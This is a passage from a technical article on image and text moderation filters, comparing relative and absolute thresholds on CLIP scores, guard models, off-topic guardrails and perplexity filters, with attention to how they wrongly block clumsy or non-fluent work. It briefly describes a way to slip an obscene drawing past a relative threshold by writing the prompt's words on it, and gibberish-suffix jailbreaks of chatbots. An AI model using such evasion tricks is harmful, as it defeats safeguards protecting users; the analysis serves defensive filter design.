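| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

All of these classifications were wrong or baseless, since the pictures showed people and a face is not evidence of a crime. Adding "child" gave CLIP a better alternative for the pictures of children, but it didn't change any picture's similarity to "criminal" or "animal". So an absolute threshold on the seven offensive labels would have flagged the same pictures before and after.

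The experiment is good evidence that the choice of reference can matter a great deal, and that adding one label can sometimes remove most of an error. But the missing label explains only part of the problem. The original list already had labels for men and women, yet CLIP still put between 9% and 19% of adults in the offensive categories after the change. The share of teenagers in those categories halved but was still about as high as the share of people in their twenties.

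The developers also had to know what was missing. They added "child" after breaking down the errors by age and seeing that they were most common for people under 20. A filter that compares uploads with a list of acceptable content has the same weakness, because it tends to block harmless things that nobody thought to list.

### What CLIP's training supports

There is a good reason to expect CLIP to be better at comparing texts than at producing meaningful raw scores. For each image in a batch, the training procedure computes a softmax across the texts and penalises the model if the true caption's share is low. If s_ij is the similarity between image i and text j, the penalty for image i is:

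loss_i = −ln( e^(s_ii/T) / Σ e^(s_ij/T) ) = ln Σ e^((s_ij − s_ii)/T)

CLIP's training loss depends only on differences between similarities, so CLIP learns to rank an image's own caption above the others. A relative threshold also compares two texts for the same image. This makes s_h = s_t a natural cutoff, because that is where CLIP would switch which text it ranks higher.

The other half of the training objective does the same for each text, comparing its true image with the other images in the batch. This half is closer to an absolute threshold, which ranks many images by their similarity to one harmful concept. CLIP's training is therefore a reason to trust the order of the scores in both designs, but it doesn't provide a cutoff for the absolute threshold.

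This argument is limited because most of the wrong captions in a batch describe something unrelated, while a safety filter may have to choose between two descriptions that are both nearly right. Radford and colleagues tested a similar choice on 515 surveillance camera images, with at least six captions for each scene. CLIP chose correctly 91.8% of the time. When they added captions that were close but wrong, such as "parking lot with red car" for a parking lot with a white car, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the close but wrong caption for 40.7% of the images.

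A harmless drawing of a wrestling match and a drawing of an assault may differ by about as much as those captions do. If so, a relative threshold would be unreliable in the cases where moderators most want help.

### Evidence from unfamiliar images

The most thorough comparison of relative and raw CLIP scores comes from a different problem, out-of-distribution detection, which means identifying images that don't belong to any of a known set of classes. For example, a program that classifies car models should detect that a photograph of a forest doesn't show a car.

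Ming and colleagues proposed a method called Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). It compares an image with a text for each of K known classes, such as "this is a photo of a dog", and takes the largest softmax share:

MCM = max e^(s_i/T) / Σ e^(s_j/T)

If this value is at least λ, the program accepts the image as belonging to a known class. Otherwise it treats the image as unfamiliar. The researchers chose λ so that the program would accept 95% of images from the known classes. The alternative is an absolute threshold, λ_raw, on the highest similarity itself.

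They proved that softmax helps under one assumption, which is that an unfamiliar image resembles all the known classes to about the same degree. To state this exactly, let s₁ and s₂ be the image's highest and second-highest similarities, and let s̄ be the average of all its similarities except the highest. The assumption is that s₂ − s̄ < δ for every unfamiliar image, where δ is a positive number. If it holds, and the temperature satisfies

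T > λ(K − 1)(λ_raw + δ − s₂) / (Kλ − 1)

then MCM accepts no more unfamiliar images than the absolute threshold does.

The reasoning takes only a few steps. An image passes MCM if Σ e^(−(s₁ − s_j)/T) ≤ 1/λ − 1, where the sum leaves out the best match. Since e^(−x) is always at least 1 − x, any image that passes must satisfy:

s₁ − s̄ ≥ T(Kλ − 1) / (λ(K − 1))

The best match must exceed the average of the others by a fixed margin. For an unfamiliar image, s̄ exceeds s₂ − δ, so s₁ must exceed s₂ − δ plus that margin. If the temperature is above the bound, this total exceeds λ_raw, and the absolute threshold would also have accepted the image.

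For a test with 100 classes, the researchers estimated λ_raw at 0.26, δ at 0.03, s₂ at 0.23 and λ at 0.011. The bound is about 0.65, so their usual temperature of 1 satisfies it. But this result is sensitive to the estimate of λ, because Kλ − 1 is close to zero. If λ were 0.0105, the bound would be about 1.25 and the theorem would no longer cover a temperature of 1.

The measured results are better evidence. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each method wrongly accepted while accepting 95% of the familiar ones, averaged over four collections of unfamiliar images:

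| Known classes | MCM (softmax, T = 1) | Highest raw similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford-Cars | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Oxford-Pet | 1.70% | 0.14% |
| Food-101 | 1.86% | 2.37% |
| ImageNet-10 | 0.33% | 2.22% |
| ImageNet-20 | 2.60% | 13.93% |
| ImageNet-1k | 42.74% | 69.08% |

The raw score worked as well as softmax for cars and better for pets. Softmax helped much more with the ImageNet class sets, particularly the larger ones. An absolute threshold can be enough when the known classes are narrow and the other images look nothing like them. With many varied classes, the highest raw similarity tends to be high for unfamiliar images too, so it helps to check how much the best match stands out from the rest. MCM still accepted more than 40% of unfamiliar images in the hardest test.

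Averaging the text embeddings from five templates further reduced the share of unfamiliar images that MCM wrongly accepted. In the ImageNet-1k test with a larger version of CLIP, it fell from 38.17% to 35.23%. The templates included "a blurry photo of a" and "a photo of many". A safety filter could average the embeddings for its harmful concepts and its reference in the same way with almost no extra computation, since it can compute the averages in advance.

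Later methods mostly try to improve the list of alternatives. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that collects a large set of "negative" labels from text databases, and another that asks a language model for, say, three categories that look like a horse. Lee and colleagues add as many neutral prompts as there are known classes. These prompts count in the softmax denominator but can't be the winning label. Lee and colleagues found that the prompts hardly affect the scores of familiar images but greatly reduce those of unfamiliar ones, and they report substantial improvements over most earlier methods on ImageNet.

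The survey doesn't rank these methods on a common test. It also warns that the published results may be too optimistic, because CLIP's training data probably included many of the supposedly unfamiliar categories. It recommends testing on specialised material instead, such as pathology slides and satellite images.

These results concern unfamiliarity, which is different from harm. A photograph of a badly injured dog still matches "dog", and a harmless doodle may match nothing. The results make it more plausible that a relative threshold would handle differences in baseline similarity well, but they don't measure what share of harmful pictures it would catch.

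### Comparing prompts with safe and harmful examples

Relative thresholds have been used more directly in text moderation, where the reference is often a set of safe examples. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski et al., 2025) presents a prompt filter called the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM), which uses the embeddings that a language model already computes while processing a prompt. MLPM averages the embeddings of harmless training prompts to get a safe prototype, and those of harmful training prompts to get a harmful prototype. A new prompt's score depends on which prototype it is closer to.

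MLPM measures closeness with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which the embeddings naturally vary a lot:

d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the prompt's embedding, μ is a prototype and Σ is a matrix describing how the embeddings vary. In the standard version of this classifier, with both classes equally common, the probability of harm is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d_safe² − d_harm²)/2))

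This has the same form as the softmax over two labels, but it uses the difference between squared distances instead of the difference between similarities. The formula printed in the paper has plain distances and no minus sign, so taken literally it would favour the farther prototype. MLPM repeats the calculation at each layer of the language model and combines the results using learned weights, many of which are zero.

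The researchers trained MLPM on WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and harmful prompts, and tested it on eight datasets. MLPM had an average F1 of 90.18% when built on the language model OLMo2-7B, compared with 88.93% for WildGuard, the best of the five guard models. With three other language models of similar size, MLPM scored between 85.95% and 88.30%, below WildGuard. It performed competitively when trained on only 1,000 examples, which makes the approach attractive for a service with its own rules.

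The method's performance depended heavily on how it measured distance. On Llama-8B, straight-line distance in the last layer gave an average F1 of 77.17%. Mahalanobis distance raised this to 86.25%, and using several layers raised it to 88.30%. All three versions used both the safe and harmful prototypes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the safe prototype contributes beyond measuring distance to the harmful one alone.

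The filter flagged only about 1% of benign prompts in one test, but a larger share in another. When Llama3-8B refused every prompt that MLPM flagged in the WildGuardMix test set, its rate of harmful answers to harmful prompts fell from 36.21% to 15.52%, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.54% to 5.93%. The harmless prompts in that set are probably harder to tell from harmful ones, so the false positive rate again depends on who is using the service.

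A reference can also be specific to each prompt, unlike a prototype, which is fixed. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a guard model, LR-Guard, that considers the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, and determines which the prompt supports better. It learned this from ARBITER, a slower model that writes out both readings. LR-Guard does the comparison internally and is about 19 times as fast when handling one prompt at a time.

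The benefit of comparing the two readings seems small so far. When trained and tested on WildGuardMix, ARBITER had an F1 of 89.10% and LR-Guard 88.87%, while WildGuard, which just labels prompts, had 88.9%. On another dataset, AEGIS 2.0, LR-Guard reached 88.00%, compared with 86.8% for a conventional guard model trained on the same data. The models also differ in other ways, so comparing the readings may not explain even this difference.

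### Harmful content that fits the task

MLPM's safe prototype stays the same whoever writes the prompt, but when the reference is the user's task, the user can affect both sides of the comparison. Drawing C got past the relative threshold because it closely matched the task, and Paint.wtf players found the same workaround.

The size of this loophole depends on how well the picture fits the task. Drawing A's task score is 0.11 above its harm score, so with m = 0 its artist could add anything that raised the harm score by up to 0.11 without being blocked, as long as the task score stayed the same. An absolute threshold of 0.25 would allow an increase of only 0.05. The relative threshold is therefore most lenient toward people who draw the prompt well, and it leaves little room for those who can't.

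The loophole is easier to use because CLIP can read. A player who added the words of the prompt to an obscene picture might raise its task score enough to pass the safety check. The game's penalty for handwriting lowered such a picture's ranking, but it wouldn't block the picture unless the developers also applied it to the safety comparison.

If the classifier scored smaller pieces of the picture, a harmful detail would dominate its own piece. But the pieces would need a different reference or an absolute threshold, because most pieces of a harmless picture don't show the whole task. One corner of "a raccoon driving a tractor" may contain only grass, so its task score would be low and the relative threshold might block it.

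The problem is worse when users write the prompt themselves, as they do with an image generator. If someone asks for a detailed scene of torture, the picture will probably match that request better than it matches a general label such as "violence", so the filter would allow it. Paint.wtf was less exposed because its players didn't choose the prompts, and Roboflow had a person review them before they went into the game.

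A service that can't vet every task by hand could screen the task's text before using it as a reference. The screen would need its own threshold, because similarities between two texts are on a different scale from those between a text and an image. It would block open requests for harmful content, but it wouldn't catch drawing C, whose task is harmless.

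## Why clumsy but harmless work gets blocked

Screening the task's text doesn't stop the relative threshold from blocking drawing B, which is clumsy but harmless. Drawing B's harm score of 0.20 is no higher than that of the skilled drawing A. Only its task score is lower, at 0.19 instead of 0.31, because it doesn't look much like the prompt.

### How poor execution leads to a block

CLIP gives even unrelated pictures and texts a similarity score above zero. *DrawSim-PD* (2026), which describes a system for simulating pupils' science drawings, says that unrelated pairs typically score below 0.15. For matching pairs, *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) found an average score of 0.278 between AI-generated pictures and summaries of their prompts. The gap between unrelated and matching pairs may therefore be only a little more than 0.1, though both figures depend on the wording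 and the version of CLIP.

A harmless drawing's harm score should stay near its baseline however well the artist draws, because nothing in the picture resembles the harmful concept. The task score starts much higher, but it drops towards its own baseline as the drawing gets harder to recognise, and may fall below the harm score.

For a rough model, let q measure how recognisable a harmless drawing is, from 0 for a scribble to 1 for an excellent picture of the prompt. Let b_h and b_t be a scribble's scores for the harmful concept and the task, and let g be the most that good execution can add to the task score:

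s_h = b_h

s_t = b_t + gq

The relative threshold blocks the drawing if s_h > s_t + m, which rearranges to:

q < (b_h − b_t − m) / g

Suppose that b_h = 0.20, b_t = 0.15 and g = 0.18. With no margin, the filter blocks every harmless drawing with q below 0.28. A margin of 0.03 lowers this cutoff to 0.11 and a margin of 0.05 removes it, but a larger margin also lets more harmful pictures through. In this model, the filter effectively tests drawing ability, and the quality needed to pass depends on how the developer worded the two texts. If the task's description had the higher baseline, even a harmless scribble would pass.

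A player who fails this test has to draw better, because the drawing contains nothing offensive to remove. This might explain why the shark on MetaFilter, which didn't look much like a shark, was flagged.

### When subtraction adds noise

Subtracting the task score cancels anything that changes both scores together, which is why the relative threshold worked despite drawing D's medium. But it also adds the effect of anything that changes only the task score, including skill. Which effect is larger depends on how much each score varies and how closely the two are correlated.

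Let σ_h and σ_t be the standard deviations of the harm and task scores across harmless items, and let ρ be the correlation between them. How far an item's difference, s_h − s_t, lies from the average difference is its deviation in s_h minus its deviation in s_t. Squaring this and averaging over all items gives:

Var(s_h − s_t) = Var(s_h) + Var(s_t) − 2Cov(s_h, s_t)

The covariance equals ρσ_hσ_t, so:

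Var(s_h − s_t) = σ_h² + σ_t² − 2ρσ_hσ_t

The difference varies less than the harm score alone only if σ_t² < 2ρσ_hσ_t, which means:

ρ > σ_t / (2σ_h)

If the task score's standard deviation is more than twice the harm score's, the difference between the two scores always varies more across harmless work than the harm score alone does, because a correlation can't exceed 1.

If σ_h = 0.02, σ_t = 0.05 and the correlation is 0.5, the variance of the difference is 0.0004 + 0.0025 − 0.0010 = 0.0019. Its standard deviation is therefore about 0.044, more than double that of the harm score. If both standard deviations are instead 0.02 and the correlation is 0.8, the variance is 0.0004 + 0.0004 − 0.00064 = 0.00016, and the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.013.

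These figures are invented, but a σ_t of 0.05 is plausible for a game that anyone can play. Task scores in Paint.wtf usually range from 0.15 to 0.40. If that range covers about four standard deviations, σ_t is roughly 0.06, though some of the variation comes from differences between prompts. The second case is more like a service whose users are about equally skilled but work in different media.

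The two cases also differ in what the difference between the scores measures. In the first case, across harmless items, the difference has a correlation of −0.92 with the task score but only −0.11 with the harm score, so a filter that ranks harmless drawings by this difference mostly ranks them by how badly they match the prompt. In the second case, the correlations are −0.32 and +0.32, so the harm score matters as much as the task score.

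The spread of the harmless scores is only half of the matter, since a filter also needs a gap between the averages for harmful and harmless items. Subtraction can widen that gap. If harmful pictures tend to ignore the task, their task scores are low, which pushes their differences up. Suppose that harmful pictures average 0.06 more than harmless ones on the harm score. Suppose also that every score follows a normal distribution, that harmful pictures vary as much as harmless ones, and that the developer sets each threshold to catch 95% of harmful pictures:

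| Score used | Standard deviation | Gap between averages | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score alone | 0.020 | 0.06 | 9% |
| Difference, first case, harmful pictures on task | 0.044 | 0.06 | 61% |
| Difference, first case, harmful pictures off task | 0.044 | 0.12 | 13% |
| Difference, second case, harmful pictures on task | 0.013 | 0.06 | 0.1% |

In the third row, harmful pictures score 0.06 lower on the task than harmless ones. This doubles the gap, but the relative threshold still has more false positives than the absolute one. The relative threshold is much better when everyone is about equally skilled, as in the last row. A developer can calculate all of these quantities from the labelled sample instead of guessing which case applies.

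### Children's drawings

All this assumes that poor drawing lowers the task score. *Parallel developmental changes in children's production and recognition of line drawings* (Long, Fan and colleagues, 2024) provides a large dataset relevant to this assumption. Visitors to a children's science museum used a touchscreen kiosk to trace two shapes, then drew things such as a cat or a piano with a finger, in at most 30 seconds each. After filtering, the dataset contained 37,770 drawings of 48 things by 8,084 children aged 2 to 10.

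The study measured recognisability with a classifier built on the features of VGG-19, an older image-recognition network, and then checked the results with CLIP. The CLIP check compared each drawing with 48 labels, such as "a dog", and counted it as recognised if the correct label had the highest cosine similarity. This is close to a relative threshold, because a drawing fails whenever another label matches it better than the correct one.

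Older children's drawings were more recognisable on both measures. On a balanced set of 22,272 drawings, the VGG-19 classifier was right 38.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% for random guessing. To test whether weaker hand control explained the age difference, the researchers used the tracings to score each child's motor skill. A child whose tracing score was one standard deviation higher had about 31% higher odds of producing a recognisable drawing. Age still mattered after they controlled for tracing, time spent, number of strokes and amount of ink. A child one standard deviation older had about 29% higher odds.

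So steady hands explain only part of the improvement. Older children also included more of the parts that identify a thing, such as the handle of a cup. Including these parts was not always enough. Most of the younger children's rabbits had recognisable ears, but the classifier still failed to identify many of them. An adult with a steady hand who has never learned to draw a recognisable rabbit may have the same trouble with a drawing game.

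Even among correctly recognised drawings, the evidence for the right label increased with the age of the person drawing. If a filter's task score follows the same pattern, less skilled users would pass the filter by smaller margins even when their work is recognisable, so a small change in the scores would affect them first.

The subject of the drawing also mattered. The classifier recognised ice cream well but often confused dogs with similar animals, and children were no better at drawing the things their parents said they drew most often. As with the bumblebee prompt, some tasks will be harder to pass than others for people of equal skill.

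The study probably understates how badly real uploads can score, because the researchers excluded blank canvases, pure scribbles and drawings containing words. All the children also visited the same museum. For a separate dataset, described in *Pencils to Pixels* (2025), Nath, del Cuvillo y Schröder and Stevenson collected 444 drawings each from children and adults, who had to turn a simple shape into a picture of their choice. About 25% of the children's drawings and 16% of the adults' were hard to interpret. Because no subject was assigned, these figures aren't failure rates for a task, but they suggest that unrecognisable work is not confined to small children.

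### Sketches made in a hurry

Children of different ages differ in many ways, so an experiment that changes only the drawing conditions is useful. In *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023), 5,563 adults each saw a photograph of an object and its name, and drew it within a randomly assigned limit of 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds. This produced 89,797 usable sketches of 128 kinds of object, about 90% of them drawn with a mouse or trackpad. Because the limits were assigned at random, the differences between the groups come from the time allowed and not from who was drawing.

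The researchers then trained classifiers on the features of 17 vision models, including CLIP. The models generally recognised the sparser sketches less often and spread their predictions over more labels. People also found sparser sketches harder to recognise. When 1,709 participants labelled a sample of the sketches, choosing from 1,854 labels, they were right 3.1% of the time for four-second sketches and 19.9% for 32-second ones.

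Wrong answers were also less related to the correct label when sketches were drawn quickly. The study scored this relatedness from 0 to 1, with random answers scoring about 0.5. People's wrong answers averaged 0.63 for four-second sketches and 0.79 for 32-second ones, and the models showed the same trend. A hurried sketch of a lion is therefore more likely to get labels that have little to do with lions. In a filter, this could slightly raise the chance that an unrelated harmful label ranks first.

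SEVA varied time and detail, not skill, and its classifiers learned from labelled sketches instead of comparing sketches with text. Neither SEVA nor the museum study scored drawings against a harmful concept. They therefore support the first step of the argument, that clumsy or hasty work is harder for a model to match to its subject, but don't measure how often a safety filter would block such work.

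### Recognisable is not the same as good

Skill can affect how closely a copy resembles the original even when nobody has to draw. Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, asked 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople to reproduce reference images by writing prompts for an image generator. The CLIP similarity between the copy and the original was 0.03 lower for laypeople, after controlling for their experience with AI, and it varied more (a standard deviation of 0.041, versus 0.032 for the artists).

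A difference of 0.03 can matter even when scores are around 0.9, as these were, because thresholds act on the tail of a distribution. Suppose both groups' scores follow a normal distribution and a service rejects any copy more than two standard deviations below the artists' average. It would reject about 2% of the artists' copies and about 20% of the laypeople's. These percentages don't carry over to Paint.wtf, because similarities between two images run much higher than those between an image and a text, but a small shift in scores there would also have a large effect on the tail.

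There is also evidence that CLIP represents drawing quality itself. *PenGPT* (2026) used a language model to rate 12,704 drawings for how recognisable, complete and well proportioned they were, then fitted a linear function to CLIP's embeddings using pairs of better and worse drawings. The drawings in each pair had the same subject and source, so the function had to learn about quality and couldn't rely on what the drawings showed. This makes it plausible that quality affects similarity scores, but it doesn't tell us how much it affects the score for any particular task description.

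A more refined or detailed sketch sometimes gets a lower score. *4-Doodle* (2025), which presents a method for generating animated 3D sketches, reports a CLIP score of 0.3000 for a sketch showing only half a fish and 0.2847 for a more refined fish. In another example, the score rose from 0.3009 to 0.3288 as the number of strokes went from 16 to 32, then fell to 0.3123 at 64 strokes. These are only a handful of generated sketches, but they are a good reason not to treat the task score as a measure of artistic merit. Half a fish with a clear head may be easier to recognise than a whole one in an unusual style. A drawing scores lower when it doesn't look like what the prompt describes, so a skilled artist working in an abstract style could get a low score, as a beginner could.

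Newer models may also be better at reading rough work. *Perception Before Simulation* (2026) tested a system that uses Qwen3-VL, a recent vision-language model, to turn sketches of mechanical devices into working simulations. Out of eight devices, the system succeeded on seven when the sketches were computer-generated, and on eight, six and seven in three sets of hand-drawn sketches. Eight devices are too few to detect a small drop in success on hand-drawn sketches, and engineering sketches follow conventions that casual doodles usually don't. Still, a developer who replaces an old version of CLIP should remeasure the effect of drawing skill rather than assume it is still as large.

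### Essays with spelling mistakes

The most direct evidence that a relative threshold treats unskilled work unfairly comes from automated essay marking. In *Identifying off-topic student essays without topic-specific training data*, Higgins, Burstein and Attali (2006) wanted to detect essays that didn't answer the question. Their existing method used a fixed cutoff and needed 200 to 300 marked essays for every new question, which was impractical when teachers wrote their own questions. Their new method used a relative rule that compared the essay with its assigned question and with a set of unrelated reference questions, and accepted the essay if the assigned question was among the most similar. Similarity was the cosine between two lists of weighted word counts, so it depended on the essay and the question sharing words.

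Louis and Higgins (2010), in *Off-topic essay detection using short prompt texts*, tested a strict version, in which the assigned question had to be more similar to the essay than any of nine reference questions. They used four kinds of exam essay, with 350 on-topic essays for each of seven questions. The length of a question is its average number of content words, which leaves out words like "the":

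| Writers | Length of question | On-topic essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Learners of English | 276 | 0.73% |
| Advanced | 60 | 0.20% |
| Advanced | 13 | 2.94% |
| Learners of English | 9 | 9.73% |

When the questions were short, the filter wrongly flagged learners' essays more than three times as often as advanced writers' essays. The two groups took different exams and the learners' questions were a little shorter, which could explain part of the gap. To avoid this problem, Louis and Higgins also corrected the spelling in the essays, focusing on words that might be misspellings of words in the question, and applied the filter again. The false positive rate fell from 9.73% to 5.43% for learners, and from 2.94% to 2.53% for advanced writers.

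Correcting the spelling doesn't change what an essay argues, so about 44% of the learners' false positives came from spelling alone. The mechanism is the same as in drawing B. A learner who writes "frendly" gets no credit for matching "friendly", so the essay's similarity to the assigned question falls while its similarity to the other questions stays about the same.

The correction also raised the share of off-topic learner essays that the filter missed, from 11.07% to 12.71%. The researchers also tried adding related words to the questions, so that an essay could match "friendly" by using "amiable". The best combination of the two methods lowered the false positive rates to 4.66% for learners and 1.47% for advanced writers. Both rates were about half what they had been, but the filter still wrongly flagged learners about three times as often as advanced writers.

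This filter flagged student essays for irrelevance, not harm. It is still a useful test of the mechanism because, unlike the drawing studies, it has a working relative threshold and a false positive rate measured before and after a change in quality alone.

### Absolute thresholds on the task score

It would be a mistake to conclude that a fixed cutoff avoids the problem. Many chatbots have a filter that blocks requests outside their purpose, and such a filter often does this by blocking a request when its task score is too low:

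block if s_t < τ_t

This is an absolute threshold, but the score is similarity to the task, so it can block clumsy work for the same reason that the relative threshold blocked drawing B.

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built filters of this kind for Singapore's Government Technology Agency. The task is the system prompt, a developer's instructions that define what the chatbot is for, such as answering questions about healthcare policy. The researchers had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user requests, half of them off topic, and trained two small models on a subset. One embeds the two texts separately (a bi-encoder) and the other reads them together (a cross-encoder). They compared these with simpler methods on 17,201 pairs. If half of those pairs were off topic, as in the full dataset, the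 results imply the false positive rates in the last column:

| Method | Recall | Share of blocks that are correct | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with a fixed cutoff | 42% | 97% | 1% |
| Cross-encoder without extra training | 93% | 53% | 82% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 95% | 99% | 1% |
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | 99% | 1% |

At the researchers' cutoff, plain cosine similarity rarely blocked a legitimate request but missed more than half of the off-topic ones. A higher cutoff would catch more off-topic requests but also block on-topic ones with low similarity. This problem was severe for the untrained cross-encoder, whose threshold would have blocked about four in five legitimate requests. Training on examples nearly removed the trade-off on this test.

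The filters also serve as safety filters, on the theory that a harmful request is off topic for a chatbot with a narrow purpose. Chua and colleagues paired requests from collections of harmful prompts with random system prompts, and the trained bi-encoder blocked 99% of those from HarmBench and 97% of those from TrustLLM. A request for a cake recipe would also be off topic when paired with a random system prompt, so this high recall is expected and doesn't show that the filter can recognise harm.

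The results also don't show what happens to people who write badly. The researchers used GPT-4o to write the requests and asked for very short and multilingual ones, but they didn't report separate error rates for these. Someone who types "form reject why??" to a benefits chatbot has a legitimate question, but the text has little in common with a paragraph about eligibility rules. The model might learn to accept such a request if its training data contain enough similar ones. The agency has used the off-topic filter internally since September 2024 and typically blocks a request when its estimated probability of being off topic exceeds a cutoff between 0.4 and 0.6.

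*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent deployment that relies on plain cosine similarity, an assistant that answers engineers' questions about railway standards. It retrieves passages that seem relevant, then averages the cosine similarity between the question and those passages. If the average is below 0.3, the engineer gets a standard message instead of an answer. Otherwise, the model writes an answer, and the system withholds it if its average similarity to the passages is below 0.5.

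According to the paper, the first check identifies "incorrect, vague, or inappropriate questions". The filter registers all three only as low similarity, so an engineer who asks a vague question gets the same refusal as one who tries to misuse the system. Users had reason to be vague at times, since some had little experience with the standards and all had chosen to write in English, the language of the documents, instead of their native language.

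In the first round of testing, which covered 108 questions, the five testers saw the refusal message even when it wasn't necessary. They noticed an improvement after Russo and colleagues changed how the system retrieves passages and revised the model's instructions. Russo and colleagues don't report a false positive rate from before or after these changes. We can't attribute the unnecessary refusals to the engineers' English, because even a clear question gets a low similarity score if the system retrieves the wrong passages. The improvement after the retrieval change suggests that poor retrieval was at least part of the cause.

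### Blocking improbable text

Another kind of filter doesn't use a task at all. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and blocks it if the result is above a fixed number. Developers proposed it as a defence against attacks that add a string of gibberish to a harmful request to get a chatbot to comply. For a text with n tokens (words or pieces of words), the perplexity is:

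PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p_i )

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Suppose that a ten-token request contains two typing errors and the model gives each a probability of 0.0001. The perplexity rises to about 40, although a person would understand the request just as easily.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested how often such a filter flags ordinary requests. They note that perplexity rises immediately when a text isn't fluent or contains grammatical mistakes. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions in plain English, and ran the filter on normal instructions from AlpacaEval. They did this with five language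 models and two versions of the filter, one that scores the whole text and one that flags it if any stretch of ten tokens is too improbable.

The first version, which scores the whole text, flagged 6.3% of the ordinary requests on average, and the second, which scores ten-token stretches, flagged 8.9%. The rates varied with the choice of model, from 2.7% to 11.1% for the first version and from 2.5% to 16.2% for the second. The second version is stricter about isolated mistakes. In a 50-token request, two errors could raise the overall perplexity only from 10 to about 13, but a ten-token stretch containing both would still score about 40.

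Because of how Jain and colleagues set the threshold, their perplexity filter passed every harmful request in AdvBench while flagging harmless ones. The filter was never meant to catch plainly worded requests, but the result shows that perplexity measures fluency rather than harm. The researchers considered dropping one in ten legitimate requests untenable, and suggested using the perplexity score to decide which requests need further checks.

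The test data didn't include who wrote the flagged requests, so the test doesn't show that less skilled writers fare worse. They very likely do, because writing mistakes raise perplexity. The fixed cutoff wouldn't protect them, since their mistakes already affect the score. The same is true of any threshold τ. An absolute threshold on the harm score is safer for unskilled users only to the extent that the harm score doesn't depend on skill.

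### Can crude shapes raise the harm score?

Drawing a harmless picture badly may change its harm score, although the score stays at its baseline in the model of drawing B. In the museum study, the classifier often gave unrecognisable drawings of octopuses a high probability of being spiders. More generally, the misclassified drawings still carried some information about whether the child had tried to draw something living and how large that thing was. So a failed drawing can move towards a concept similar to the one the artist had in mind, rather than ending up equally far from every concept.

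Most clumsy drawings resemble something else harmless, such as a spider. But a clumsy drawing of two people hugging may look like a fight, a badly drawn water pistol lacks the features that would distinguish it from a real one, and a pink pig without a clear snout or tail is mostly a rounded, flesh-coloured shape. If crudeness raises the harm score of such pictures, a relative threshold becomes even more likely to block them, because crudeness also lowers their task score. An absolute threshold would also block harmless pictures once their harm scores rose above τ.

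This is fairly easy to test with SEVA, whose public sketches are labelled by subject and time limit. After removing objects that really are weapons, a developer could score the remaining sketches against "a drawing of nudity", "a drawing of a weapon" and the filter's other descriptions, then compare the average harm scores of the four-second and 32-second sketches for each subject. The developer could also compare the share of sketches above τ in each group, since a few subjects that resemble harmful ones could produce most of the false positives while barely changing the average. Time limits are only a substitute for skill, so a service would still need to repeat the test on its own users' work.

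## Checking that a score means the same for every user

If a filter gives each of a group of drawings a 70% chance of being harmful, about 70% of those by beginners should be harmful, and about 70% of those by experts. If the shares differ, a single threshold holds beginners and experts to different standards. Comparing the average harm scores of four-second and 32-second sketches wouldn't test for this, because it would show only whether crude drawings score higher.

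### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of harm at every value p:

P(harmful | score = p) = p

Calibration is separate from ranking, which is whether harmful items score higher than harmless ones. If a filter gives every harmful item 0.52 and every harmless item 0.51, a threshold between the two makes no mistakes, but the scores are badly wrong as probabilities. If 1% of uploads are harmful, a filter that scores every upload 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling harmful uploads from harmless ones.

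The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the items into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the harmful share in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score_b − harmful share_b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b and N is the total. An invented set of 1,000 items might look like this:

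| Items | Average score | Harmful items | Harmful share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.05 | 21 | 3% | 2 points |
| 200 | 0.50 | 60 | 30% | 20 points |
| 100 | 0.90 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.074, or 7.4%. It is this low only because most items are plainly harmless. In the two bins where the decision is difficult, the scores are off by 20 percentage points.

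Most studies of guard models use a slightly different version, which compares the model's confidence in its verdict with its accuracy. A harm probability of 0.1 then counts as 90% confidence in "safe". Errors can cancel in this version. Suppose a guard has 90% confidence in its verdict on each item in a set. It blocks half of the items, and 80% of those are harmful. It allows the other half, and all of those are harmless. Its accuracy is 90%, so the measured error is zero, although its harm probabilities are 10 points too high in both halves.

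### Why a similarity is not a probability

A cosine similarity must be converted into a probability before its expected calibration error (ECE) is meaningful, and rescaling it to a range of 0 to 100 doesn't do that. If harm scores run from 0.15 to 0.40, the formula 100 × (s − 0.15)/0.25 turns a similarity of 0.29 into 56, regardless of how many pictures with that similarity are harmful.

The probability also depends on what people upload. With π for the harmful share of all items, and f₁(s) and f₀(s) for how common a similarity s is among harmful and harmless items, Bayes' rule gives:

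P(harmful | s) = π f₁(s) / (π f₁(s) + (1 − π) f₀(s))

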